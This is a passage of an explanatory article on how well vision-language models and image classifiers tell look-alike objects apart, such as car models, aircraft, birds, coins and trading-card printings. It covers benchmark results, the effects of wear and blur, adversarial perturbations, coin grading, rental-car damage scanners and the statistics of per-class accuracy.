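| CUB-200-2011 | 85.60% | 91.65% | 93.10% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 66.19% | 78.88% | 95.40% |

The fine-tuned model made about three times as many errors as the purpose-built one on cars, and about seven times as many on aircraft. The fine-tuned scores for every collection except aircraft match those of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, so a newer model might narrow the gap. But in a separate experiment, InternVL scored only 66% to 69% on aircraft after fine-tuning.

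Models without such fine-tuning once did far worse. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) showed ten of them the Stanford Cars test photographs and asked what was in each. Without a list of classes to choose from, GPT-4 gave the right label for 0.1% of the photographs, Claude 3 for 0.3% and LLaVA-1.5 for 0.0%.

Those scores make the problem look worse than it is, because an answer counted as right only if it contained the whole label. "A Tesla Model S" would be marked wrong if the label also gave the year. When the question listed all 196 classes, GPT-4 reached 58.2% and Gemini Pro 66.6%. EVA-G, a network that compares a picture with each class name and picks the closest match, reached 90.2% on the same cars.

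Models that answer in their own words are still hard to score. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "conifer" when shown a Norway spruce, which is correct but not specific. They propose partial credit based on separate measures of correctness and specificity. This seems a fair way to grade a model, but a card dealer who learns a card's name and not its printing still doesn't know its price.

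*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) addresses the problem through its prompt, which tells GPT-4o to give the most specific label that fits and to avoid generic terms such as "dog" or "car". The paper also points out that some benchmark classes are nearly impossible to tell apart by sight. One pair looks the same from the front, the angle most of the photographs show, so confusing the two is not a fault in the model.

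### Seeing a difference without naming it

LLaVA-1.5 named none of the cars in Zhang and colleagues' test. But when the researchers trained a linear probe on the features from its last layer, after the picture had passed through the language model, the probe labelled 82.8% of the cars correctly. The information needed to tell the cars apart was still present at that layer, but LLaVA-1.5 had not learned to turn it into the right names.

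They traced this to the training data. On ImageNet, the models were more accurate on classes they had seen more often in training. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on labelled cars raised its accuracy to about 90%, so generating a class name is not inherently a worse way to classify than scoring a fixed list of classes.

Some detail disappears before the image features reach the language model. Yu and colleagues ran linear probes on LLaVA's features before and after the connector converted them, then retrained the connector on captions that named the exact class.

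| Collection | Before alignment | After, with ordinary captions | After, with exact class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 94.3% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 87.6% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 81.2% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| CUB birds | 79.8% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| DeepFashion (clothes) | 69.9% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

The average loss with ordinary captions was 3.4 points. Yu and colleagues blame it partly on vague captions. One training caption reads "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle". Training on captions like this does little to make a connector preserve the details that separate one small brown bird from another. Exact class names recovered most of the loss for dogs, about half for cars and less than a third for birds. Longer, more detailed captions recovered less on all five collections.

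A loss of a few points can't explain why a model names no cars, so the missing link between features and names must account for most of that failure. Fine-tuning can also raise a model's naming accuracy above its probe score. LLaVA reached 85.6% on birds after fine-tuning, compared with 79.8% for a probe on its original features. The language model can combine features in more complicated ways than a linear probe can.

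More recent models still had this gap in specialised subjects. FG-BMK includes 27 aircraft types seen from above. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL's features identified them with 96.0% accuracy, while the model itself answered 71.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For LLaVA the figures were 94.8% and 60.3%. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the models answered without any, but the probes' accuracy shows that the features separate the aircraft well. Yu and colleagues think the gap arises because the names of these aircraft are too rare in the training text and captions.

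For ordinary aircraft photographs, they reach the opposite conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.8% on multiple-choice questions about FGVC-Aircraft, but a probe on its features scored only 62.1%, which they take as a sign that the features are the weak point. The comparison doesn't support this very well, because the probe had to pick one of 100 aircraft variants, while the model picked from the options listed in each question. On the aircraft seen from above, the probe scored higher than the model even though it had to choose among all 27 types.

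A few models can also generate pictures, which gives another way to test whether they link a name to an appearance. Yu and colleagues gave three of these models the names of birds, aircraft and flowers, had them generate a picture for each, and used linear probes to classify the results. For UniWorld-V1, the probe identified 62.8% of real aircraft photographs but 27.0% of generated aircraft pictures. For BAGEL, the figures were 53.7% and 13.3%. Accuracy fell less on flowers for all three models. The generated aircraft often lacked the features that define their type, though this may be partly because the models draw poorly.

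A model's ability to name things also varies within a single subject. LLaVA's true/false accuracy was nearly 90% for some bird species and about 30% for others. Guessing would score 50%, so for the worst species the model had probably attached the name to the wrong kind of bird. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures of each species, its accuracy was high for all of them, so no species was inherently too hard. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash were uneven too.

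Yu and colleagues found that the bird species hardly appear in LLaVA's image training data. They conclude that LLaVA's uneven knowledge of the birds comes largely from its language model, whose training text covered some species more than others. That is plausible, but LLaVA's image encoder was trained separately on web pictures and could have acquired uneven knowledge there.

### What improves fine-grained knowledge

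In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) compared models and their encoders on the same list of options. They tested 15 open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including LLaVA, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, on flowers, pet breeds, dishes and ImageNet classes. Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

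They also chose wrong options that were hard to rule out. For most of the pictures, a separate image-and-text network ranked all the class names by how well they fitted the picture, and the four best-fitting wrong names became the alternatives. This preserved most of the difficulty. CLIP, a widely used encoder that can also match pictures to class names by itself, was 75.2% accurate when choosing among all 102 flowers and 78.3% with the five options.

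Most of the models scored well below their own encoders. Molmo averaged 68.4% on the four collections, while the CLIP encoder inside it scored 86.7%. Qwen2-VL, the best model at 87.9%, still trailed its encoder by 4.6 points. The encoders' features were evidently good enough for higher scores, which supports Zhang and colleagues' 2024 finding.

Scores on general tests were a poor guide to fine-grained accuracy. CogVLM and a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT both averaged about 48% on eight general tests that asked questions about pictures. On the fine-grained questions, CogVLM scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT 58.1%.

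To find the causes, Ghosh and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA with different components and training steps. The table shows one sequence of cumulative changes. "General" is the average score on three general tests.

| Change | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no caption training | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the connector on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Newer language model (Qwen2) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
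| Better image encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Also train the language model on captions | 73.4% | 49.9% |

The newer language model helped about equally on fine-grained and general tests. The better encoder and the extra training of the language model each raised fine-grained accuracy by about five points and hardly changed the general score. These are averages, and the effects varied between individual collections. For example, the newer language model raised accuracy on pets from 45.3% to 56.6% but lowered it on flowers from 50.0% to 46.9%.

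Longer, human-written captions made little difference to accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues compared web captions averaging ten words with human descriptions averaging 169. In the last set-up, accuracy was 73.4% with the web captions and 72.3% with the descriptions. This fits Yu and colleagues' result that exact class names preserve more detail than long captions, which can omit the species name.

All these changes together still left the model about 12 points behind a version of Qwen2-VL with the same final training. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the amount of training material, but lacked the resources to test this explanation. Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words, or pieces of words or pictures), thousands of times as much as in these experiments. The four collections Ghosh and colleagues used don't include car models or printings, so it's an assumption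 that the same changes would help there.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, how an encoder was trained affected accuracy more than its size did. Enlarging DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures, raised its average accuracy by 0.6 points, and enlarging it again added 0.3. The smallest DINOv2 they tested beat BEiT3, a larger encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and text, by 8.1 points on birds and 9.5 on dogs.

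### Blur, changed colours and deliberate disturbance

Yu and colleagues altered the test pictures in several ways to see how easily the answers changed. A moderate blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's multiple-choice accuracy on aircraft from 94.8% to 87.7%, and a stronger one to 80.8%. Under the stronger blur, its true/false accuracy fell from 89.6% to 61.7%, not far above chance. InternVL3 lost only about four points on the same true/false questions, so sensitivity to blur varies considerably between models.

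Changing the object's colour hurt performance more than removing colour from the background. On dogs, a grey background lowered Qwen2.5-VL's multiple-choice score by about one point, while changed fur colours lowered it by nearly seven. On flowers, the drops were about two and 13 points respectively. These models evidently relied less on background shortcuts than some of the older networks did. The drops from changed colours may not be a fault, since colour helps to define some flower species and dog breeds, and a recoloured picture may no longer match its label.

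The harshest test used disturbances calculated to cause errors. The method, called projected gradient descent, works out for each pixel value x whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small step in that direction:

new x = x + (step size) × sign(change in loss / change in x)

It keeps the picture close to the original by cutting back any total change that exceeds a fixed limit, then repeats the process. Yu and colleagues applied this method to four image networks, first on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday classes, and then on CUB birds.

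| Network | CIFAR-100, original → disturbed | CUB, original → disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 93.05% → 50.76% | 88.95% → 24.94% |
| CoCa | 86.94% → 52.23% | 79.89% → 23.40% |
| DINOv2 | 93.38% → 42.39% | 91.64% → 25.94% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 89.81% → 72.15% | 88.83% → 73.85% |

The first three networks lost 35 to 51 points on everyday classes and 56 to 66 on birds. Narrow gaps between the logits of look-alike classes would produce this pattern. But the network trained on ImageNet labels lost slightly less on birds than on everyday classes, so networks aren't inevitably more fragile on fine-grained classes.

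This attack requires access to the network's weights and chooses the changes that do the most damage, unlike glare or dirt on a real photograph. The results are a poor estimate of how often classifiers mislabel ordinary pictures. They are more relevant when someone wants a classifier to mislabel an item and can download its model.

### Misleading hints and answers from memory

A false hint in the question can reduce a model's accuracy more than a bad photograph can. Yu and colleagues added hints such as "the bird in the image seems to be a black-footed albatross" to questions about other birds. Qwen2.5-VL's true/false accuracy on CUB fell from 71.49% to 28.69%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and InternVL3's fell from 62.48% to 41.54%.

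Multiple-choice questions offered some protection. With the hint, Qwen2.5-VL still chose the right bird 63.0% of the time, down from 74.0%, about the same loss as the strongest blur caused. Yu and colleagues suggest that a list of options makes the model compare them, whereas a true/false question only requires it to accept or reject a statement. The protection wasn't reliable, though, since the hint cut the same model's multiple-choice accuracy on CIFAR-100's everyday classes from 91.2% to 64.6%.

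Users supply hints like this without meaning to. A seller who writes "I think this is the rare printing, is that right?" combines a true/false question with a hint. It would be safer to ask which of the known printings the picture shows, without including a guess.

The hint can also come from the model's own memory. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, changed the logos of three car brands, and gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth. They then asked five models simple, neutral questions about the pictures, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer ones.

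All five models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, including 17.57% for shoe logos, 2.50% for mammals, 1.01% for birds and 0.44% for car logos.

The perfect scores on the originals don't prove that the models could count, since a model can answer "two" for a chicken without counting its legs. But poor counting would produce many different wrong numbers, and in 75.7% of cases the models gave the answer that would have been right for the normal object. Picture size had only a marginal effect between 384 and 1,152 pixels, so lost resolution wasn't the main cause either.

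Two further experiments by Vo and colleagues suggest that the familiar surroundings trigger the remembered answer. Accuracy rose by 21 points when they masked out the background, and fell by two to six points when they printed the subject's name on the picture. Longer reasoning before the answer helped up to a point, with accuracy reaching about 40% on a subset of the questions, but reasoning beyond that point was associated with lower accuracy.

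Models also made mistakes on unfamiliar images. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or lines followed a regular pattern except in one cell. No model could have remembered these grids, yet the models' answers for the odd cell often followed the surrounding pattern.

Like the four-striped logo, a rare printing or a counterfeit badge matches the familiar version in almost every respect. Asking a model about the detail that differs, instead of the object's name, may not stop it from giving the common answer, since Vo and colleagues' questions were already about the detail.

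## What happens when the object is worn, damaged or altered?

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on. A new camera or dim lighting causes one, and a photographer can often undo it by retaking the picture. Wear is harder to undo because it changes the object itself. Handling rubs away small raised letters and thin printed lines long before it changes the outline of a coin or the layout of a card. Wear therefore tends to remove the detail that distinguishes two look-alike classes and leave the features they share. A worn 2011 sedan still looks nothing like a pickup, so most of the extra errors should be confusions with the nearest look-alike.

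The gap between two logits shows how little wear this takes. In the trading-card example, where one card in 200 is the rare printing, the base rate alone puts the rare printing's logit log(199), or about 5.3, below the common one's. Suppose a fresh mark raises the rare printing's logit by 8 relative to the common one's (an invented number), and let s be the share of that evidence that survives:

z_rare − z_common = 8s − 5.3

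On a new card, s is 1, the gap is 2.7 and the rare printing has a probability of 94%. The gap reaches zero when s is 0.66, so losing about a third of the evidence is enough to change the label.

A mark that has worn off has the same effect as one the photograph doesn't show: the classifier labels the card "common". Suppose the mark is legible on 60% of the cards, whichever printing they belong to, and the classifier reads every legible mark correctly. A dealer with 10,000 cards would get these results:

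| True printing | Labelled common | Labelled rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,950 | 0 | 9,950 |
| Rare | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The classifier is 99.8% accurate but finds only 60% of the rare cards, and any mistake on a legible mark would lower that figure. At the prices given earlier, selling the other 20 rare cards as common ones would cost the dealer $39,600, though worn cards sell for less.

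Wear can be a weak clue to the printing. If the rare printing is older and its mark is legible on only 40% of its cards, a card with an illegible mark is slightly more likely to be rare than the average card. The probability is still below 1%, so the classifier labels such cards "common" and finds at most 40% of the rare ones.

Some look-alikes differ in whether they have a mark, as when one coin has a mint mark and the other has none. If the mint mark has worn off, the coin looks like one that never had a mark, even in a sharp photograph, unless wear elsewhere shows that the coin is worn. This makes a missing mark harder to detect than blur, which is visible in the photograph. The resulting errors are all marked coins classified as unmarked.

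### Worn coins

Ancient coins offer the best test of these predictions because dealers routinely grade their condition. In *Ancient Roman Coin Retrieval*, Fare and Arandjelović (2017) collected auction photographs of 600 Roman silver coins, six from each of 100 types. Of each six, two were in fine condition, two in very fine and two in extremely fine. A fine coin shows the main parts of the design, a very fine one also keeps details such as creases in clothing, and an extremely fine one looks much as it did when it left the mint. They note that the lettering is among the first things to wear.

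Their methods predate the use of neural networks on ancient coins. The software picked out distinctive points in a photograph, described the small pattern around each and looked for the coin with the most similar mix of patterns. Some versions also divided the coin into wedges to record roughly where each pattern was. Soft wedges overlap, so a pattern near a border counts towards both sides.

| Method | Fine | Very fine | Extremely fine |
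|---|---|---|---|
| No wedges | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Three wedges with hard borders | 7.7% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Four soft wedges | 6.1% | 9.7% | 10.1% |

Guessing among 100 types would be right about 1% of the time. The best method did worse on the most worn coins, as expected, but with 200 coins in each grade, the difference between 6.1% and 10.1% is only about eight coins. With hard borders, accuracy was higher on the more worn coins. Fare and Arandjelović suggest that well-preserved coins show more of each engraver's quirks, which are little help in identifying the type. Extra detail evidently helps only if the classifier can tell which details distinguish one type from another.

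Accuracies this low reveal little about how current networks handle wear. In *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?*, Reid and Arandjelović (2026) write that the effect of a coin's grade on accuracy has received little attention, and they cite the 2017 study for it.

More recent work gives indirect evidence. The large design on the back of a coin should survive wear better than the lettering. *Deep Ancient Roman Republican Coin Classification via Feature Fusion and Attention* (Anwar, Anwar and colleagues, 2019) reports a network that recognised 228 such designs with over 98% accuracy, although most of the coins were eroded. On coin types absent from its training data, the network's accuracy ranged from 68% to 96%.

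Reading the letters is harder. Anwar (2026), in *Reading Legends on Ancient Coins*, trained networks to find individual letters in 5,654 photographs of Roman coins, using 38,808 letters that people had outlined by hand. The network with the best overall score found 86.7% of the letters, and 87.9% of its detections were correct. If it missed letters independently, it would find every letter of a six-letter name only about 42% of the time. Even that figure probably overstates performance on worn coins, because people can outline only the letters they can still see. Anwar also explains that buried coins collect a mineral layer that fills the spaces between letters, so the lettering can become unreadable without being rubbed away.

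These two results come from different photographs and different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of wear, but they do fit the prediction that shapes outlast lettering. Reid and Arandjelović also describe a network that identified emperors from their portraits. It was right about 85% of the time, and the right emperor was among its top three guesses about 95% of the time, so in roughly two-thirds of its errors the right emperor was its second or third guess. Those figures don't separate worn coins from well-preserved ones.

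The closest look-alikes in this field are coins of the same type struck from different dies, the engraved stamps that press the design into the metal. They may differ only in the arrangement of a ribbon on a laurel wreath. *Unsupervised Statistical Learning for Die Analysis in Ancient Numismatics* (2021), which sorted 2,866 images of the emperor Nero's silver coins by die, calls differences in how well the coins were preserved its biggest challenge.

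A coin can lack detail even when it isn't worn. Fare and Arandjelović point out that a badly centred strike can leave part of the inscription off the coin, and that dies also wear down. To an untrained eye, a fresh coin from a worn die can look identical to a worn coin from a fresh die, though a reasonably skilled collector can tell them apart. Software could make the same mistake, which matters more for judging the coin's condition than for identifying it.

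One proposed remedy is to restore the coin digitally before classifying it. Reid and Arandjelović describe a network that redraws lost detail. Some results looked convincing, but they had no pictures of the same coins when new, so they couldn't check whether the added detail was right. This is a serious problem with look-alikes, because a network that fills in a missing mark will probably draw the version most common in its training data, and the restored picture then appears to confirm the common label.

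### Damaged and modified cars

The evidence on damaged cars is weaker. *CarDD* (2022), which introduces a collection of car-damage photographs, says that models trained on undamaged vehicles are not effective on damaged ones, but it makes this claim in its review of earlier research and gives no measurement there.

*MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect. This multiple-choice test for vision-language models includes about 100 questions on photographs of damaged cars. The models answered each question twice, once with only the photograph of the damaged car and once with five additional photographs of the same kind of car undamaged. The questions had about four options, so guessing would score around 25%.

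| Model | Damaged car alone | With intact reference photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 47.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 42.2% | 54.9% |

Hu and colleagues did not test the same cars undamaged and on their own, so the effect of damage can only be estimated roughly, from the gains of 5 to 20 points that models made when given reference photographs. In those tests the photographs always showed the right car intact, so a model could name that car and ignore the damaged one. When an automatic search chose the photographs, and could pick the wrong car, GPT-4o's accuracy was 54.9%, lower than with no references. Newer models have replaced all four that were tested, and it's unclear how far the figures apply to them.

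In one example, *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* (2024) asked GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, to name a badly damaged car. GPT-4V identified the car as a BMW from the grille and emblem, and recognised it as an X-series SUV, but could not tell whether it was an X3 or an X5 because of the damage and the viewing angle.

Wear moves s, the surviving share of the evidence, towards zero, but a modification can make it negative. If someone puts a 2012 badge on a 2011 sedan, for example, the badge becomes evidence for the wrong year. The more weight a classifier gives to the badge, the more confident its mistake will be. A classifier that relied on paint and background would be unaffected, but it also couldn't tell the two years apart.

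Insurers want to know whether a car has been modified, as well as its make and model. *INS-MMBench* (2024) tests whether models can pick a car's make, model and year from a list and whether they can tell if a car has been modified. In one published example, three models all answered that a car was modified, and one of them, Qwen-VL-Max, named the aftermarket wheels and lowered suspension. That was an easy test, though, because the question was yes-or-no and the car was obviously altered. A counterfeit badge would probably be harder to detect because it is supposed to look original.

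*Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) prompts a vision-language model to identify a car's make, model and range of years, and to report separately whether anything, such as a wide-body kit, an aftermarket bumper or a bike rack, has changed its length or width. The model can then identify a modified car correctly and also indicate that its factory dimensions no longer apply. Neither part of the prompt covers changes that don't affect size, such as a swapped badge.

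None of these tests separates dirt from damage. Mud over a badge hides the distinguishing detail just as wear does, but cleaning the badge can reveal it again.

### Corrupted pictures and sellers' photographs

Researchers have studied damaged pictures much more than damaged objects, because software can produce damaged pictures in any quantity. The best-known test is ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). According to *MoireDB* (2025), it covers 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. The results are averaged into one score, the mean corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, and the more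 accurate ResNets that followed. *MoireDB* reports that such corruption still significantly lowers accuracy on pictures that people recognise easily.

Most of ImageNet's classes are broad, so ImageNet-C is of little use for studying look-alikes. Blur is the corruption most like wear, and in tests by Yu and colleagues it lowered the accuracy of vision-language models on aircraft types. But it is a poor substitute for wear, because blur softens the whole picture, while wear starts with the raised or exposed parts and leaves the rest sharp. Creases and scratches also add fine lines that a classifier could mistake for printing. A direct test would be to photograph the same cards or coins before and after wear, then record which labels changed and what they changed to.

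Much of what is known about used goods photographed by their sellers comes from the people who build the tools. SplitShot's *Scan a Pokémon card with your phone*, the page of a free price-checking tool, warns that glare from shiny cards, creases and older card fonts make the text harder to read. If the scan fails, users can type the card's name, but that doesn't necessarily identify the printing. Sellers may also improve goods before photographing them. According to Anwar, coins on auction websites may have been chemically treated to make them shine, so a network trained on auction pictures may have seen few coins as dull as those people find in a drawer.

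### When condition is the label

Wear makes a card or coin harder to identify, but a grader has to measure it. Coin dealers use the Sheldon scale, which runs to 70 and reserves grades from 60 upwards for coins that never circulated. Skoltech (2026), a Russian research university, announced three studies of automated grading. It explained that grading differs from ordinary classification because two coins with nearly the same design, denomination and date can receive different grades for slight differences in condition. Neighbouring grades are in effect look-alike classes, but unlike car models they have an order, so confusing 64 with 65 is a smaller mistake than confusing 64 with 58. Skoltech's first system takes the neighbouring grades into account when it turns the networks' probabilities into an answer. Skoltech says the new methods grade more precisely than earlier ones, but its announcement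 includes no figures.

*Feature Engineering vs. Deep Learning for Automated Coin Grading* (Dogra, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs on 1,785 professionally graded Saint-Gaudens Double Eagles, American gold coins whose value can differ by thousands of dollars from one grade to the next. A small neural network used 202 measurements of each coin. Most of these described how sharp the edges were in each of eight slices of the coin, because wear smooths edges. A larger network used the same measurements and the photographs, shrunk to 224 pixels.

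The table shows how often each network matched the professional grade. The last row is calculated from the number of test coins in each grade.

| Program | Exact grade | Within one | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 86% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Larger network | 31% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Answering "64" every time | 31% | 74% | 92% | 96% |

The larger network had learned to answer 64, the commonest grade, for nearly every coin. The last row shows how weak a tolerance of two or three grades is as a test, since a program that never looked at the coin would pass more than 90% of the time. (The larger network's 88% is puzzling. The grade-by-grade results have it answering 64 almost without exception, which should give about 74%.)

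Dogra and colleagues conclude that expert-designed measurements beat deep learning when data is scarce. Their third program casts doubt on this, because it used the measurements without the photographs, in a simpler statistical method, and scored 30%. The small network differed in its training data, which they had artificially balanced so that rare grades counted as much as common ones. This balancing may have mattered more than the measurements.

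The 86% is also surprisingly high. Human graders agree to within one grade only 85–90% of the time, according to a figure cited by Dogra and colleagues, and matching the professionals' exact grade 86% of the time would be much harder. The errors are also odd, because grading mistakes should mostly be off by one grade, but only 2% of the coins were one grade off and 12% were further off. The coins all came from one dealer, and a test on another dealer's coins would show whether the result holds.

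Other figures are hard to compare because they use different tolerances. Chen's Virginia Tech thesis, *Development of an Automated Coin Grading System*, reports 91.3% accuracy across five types of coin, but counts any answer within four grades as correct. Its 95.1% for Franklin half dollars is much more impressive because it allows an error of only one grade. In a text carried by The Numismatic Bibliomania Society, Vardera, a company that sells coin-recognition software, claims 98.5% accuracy for identifying coins and 96% for grading them. The grading figure could be excellent or trivial, depending on the tolerance and the mix of coins.

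Human graders don't always agree with themselves either. PSA, a company that grades trading cards from 1 to 10, seals each card in a plastic case with its grade. MLB Daily Dingers (2025), a baseball site, relays a report in The Athletic about a YouTuber who took 189 cards graded 9 out of their cases and sent them back to PSA, which graded 81 of them (43%) as 10s. Another collector resubmitted 15 cards and received higher grades for 11.

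Someone paying to have cards regraded has good reason to pick the strongest ones, so 43% is probably too high for 9s in general. It still limits how accurate automated grading of cards like these can be. If each card has a 43% chance of a 10 whenever PSA grades it, the best possible program would answer 9 every time and match PSA's next grade only 57% of the time. To score much higher on such cards, a program would have to predict changes in the grader's judgment. AGS's *Cracking Slabs* (2024) similarly complains that the same grader may give a card a different score weeks later, but AGS sells its own card-grading service.

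### Rental cars and small marks

Disputes over automated condition checks became more widely known in 2025, when Hertz customers began to complain about charges for small marks on rental cars. Hertz had started installing scanners at US airports in late 2024, and in April 2025 it announced a partnership with their maker, UVeye. Customers drive through a scanner when they collect a car and when they return it. *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) describes a renter whom Hertz charged $440 for a scuffed wheel. Weeks later, The Drive published *Hertz AI Scanner Charges $350 for Tiny 'Dings' on Rental* (2025).

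An August 2025 letter to Hertz from Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) describes a renter who received a $195 bill for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had noticed. The bill included $80 for the repair and $115 in fees. Hertz offered to accept $130 if the renter paid within a day. To appeal, customers had to use a chatbot that could only flag a case for later review by a person. The renter with the scuffed wheel tried email instead and learned that a reply could take ten business days, by which time the seven-day discount would have expired.

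According to TechSpot, Hertz says one fee covers the cost of detecting and estimating the damage and the other covers the cost of handling the claim. In the $195 case, customer service stood by the scanner's finding. UVeye advertises that its technology detects five times as much damage as manual checks and captures six times the total value.

Finding five times as much damage doesn't show that a scanner is accurate, because false alarms would also raise the count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 1,000 returned cars have new damage, and that a scanner finds 29 of them but also flags about 19 (2%) of the 970 undamaged cars. It would be right about 98% of the time, but about 40% of the cars it flagged would have no new damage. In the letter, the senator asked Hertz for the real figures, including the accuracy of its scanners and employees, and the number of claims in which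 an employee had seen no damage.

Finding a mark is also a different task from deciding whether it is new. To decide that, the software has to match two scans of the same car, and dirt that covers an old scratch at collection could make it look new on return. Even when the software is correct, the mark may not be worth charging for. The complaints about the wheel and the dings were largely about this, since a real scuff doesn't necessarily justify a $440 bill.

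The rental industry has since partly conceded the point. Romjue (2026), in *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*, calls the episode a public relations setback and describes a panel on it at the industry's trade show in May 2026. The article leaves rental companies to decide what to do with a scan, and advises them to tell renters that the scanner will record the car at both checkout and return.

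## What does a high benchmark score leave out?

The purpose-built classifier in Yu and colleagues' comparison scored 97.1% on Stanford Cars, which means it got about 233 of the 8,041 test photographs wrong. The score doesn't show how those errors were distributed among the 196 classes of car. If they were spread evenly, there would be little more than one per class. But a classifier that mislabelled every photograph in five classes, and only 28 photographs in all the others, would have the same score.

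### What 41 photographs can show

Publishing the accuracy of each class would help, but those figures are imprecise because each class has only about 41 test photographs. Suppose a classifier labels all 41 photographs of one car correctly. If its true error rate on that car is p, the chance of a perfect score on n photographs is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, an error rate remains plausible as long as this chance is at least 5%, so the highest plausible rate is the solution of

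(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors on n test photographs of a class, its true error rate on that class could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 41 photographs the limit is about 7%, so a classifier with a perfect score on a class may still get one in 14 new photographs of that class wrong. If it makes three errors in 41, the plausible range for its error rate is about 2.5% to 19%.

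A classifier would have to label 300 photographs of a class without a mistake to show that its error rate on that class is below 1%. Testing all 196 classes this way would take 58,800 photographs, about seven times as many as the test contains.

Luck also makes some classes look easier or harder than they are. If the classifier's true accuracy were exactly 97.1% on every class, about 59 of the 196 classes would still have a perfect test score, and about six would score 90% or lower. The lowest class scores on a single test are therefore partly due to bad luck.

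The overall score is more precise, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points either way. That is still wide compared with the differences researchers report, since new fine-grained methods often beat the previous best by only a few tenths of a point. (Two networks tested on the same photographs share many mistakes, so a comparison between them is somewhat more precise than their separate margins suggest.)

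### The photographs that every network misses

In their 2024 paper *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues looked at errors photograph by photograph instead of comparing overall scores. They used five image collections: Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, CUB, NABirds and a set of Danish fungi. On each collection they trained six kinds of network: ResNet-50, a vision transformer and four specialised fine-grained methods built on one or the other. They trained each kind five times from different random starting points, making 30 networks per collection.

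Their simplest measure, prediction overlap, is the number of the 30 networks that label a photograph correctly. They call a photograph easy if all 30 are right, hard if between one and ten are right, and elusive if none are. Every collection had many easy photographs and a smaller group of elusive ones. In CUB, about 220 of the 5,794 test photographs (3.8%) were elusive.

That is far more than chance would produce. If 30 networks were each 90% accurate and made their mistakes independently, they would almost never all get the same photograph wrong. The mistakes must have common causes, either in the photographs and their labels or in what the networks share. All 30 learned from the same training photographs and started from weights trained on ImageNet, so a network trained differently might get some of the "elusive" photographs right.

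Prediction rank measures how badly a network misclassified a photograph. For each photograph, the researchers sorted a network's logits from highest to lowest, found the position of the correct class, averaged that position over all 30 networks, and scaled the result. A photograph whose true species usually comes second is a near miss, which is typical of look-alikes. If the true species comes 80th, the photograph probably has some other problem, such as a wrong label or a bird hidden by leaves. On average, the correct class was close to the top, but some photographs ranked much worse than others of the same class, and difficult classes also contained easy photographs.

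Their third measure, pairwise class confusion, compares two classes at a time. Take the common tern and Forster's tern, two similar seabirds. For each photograph of either species, a network gives one probability for "common tern" and another for "Forster's tern", which together mark a point on a graph. The photographs of one species form one cloud of points and those of the other species form another. If P and Q are the distributions of the two clouds, the measure is

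D(P, Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

S = [D(P, Q) + D(Q, P)] / 2

S is zero when the clouds coincide and grows as they separate. It was 0.52 for the two terns and 35.91 for the common tern and the American pipit, a small songbird. A confusion matrix counts only the final labels, so it doesn't show whether a label was correct by a narrow or wide margin. S also reflects the labels that were correct by a narrow margin, which a little glare or wear could change.

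Anderson and colleagues also checked whether the object's position, proportions or size affected difficulty. In most collections none of these mattered much, but networks missed more of the small birds in NABirds. Unusual poses, camouflage and distracting objects were common among the difficult photographs, though the researchers warn against treating these as proven causes. They found no obvious reason why some photographs were difficult.

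Their results also cast doubt on rankings. When they trained all six methods the same way, WSDAN beat SIMTrans, a newer method. Anderson and Farrell (2024) add on the study's web page that the retrained methods tended to score lower than in the papers that introduced them. Part of a new method's lead may therefore come from its training settings.

### The same species in other photographs

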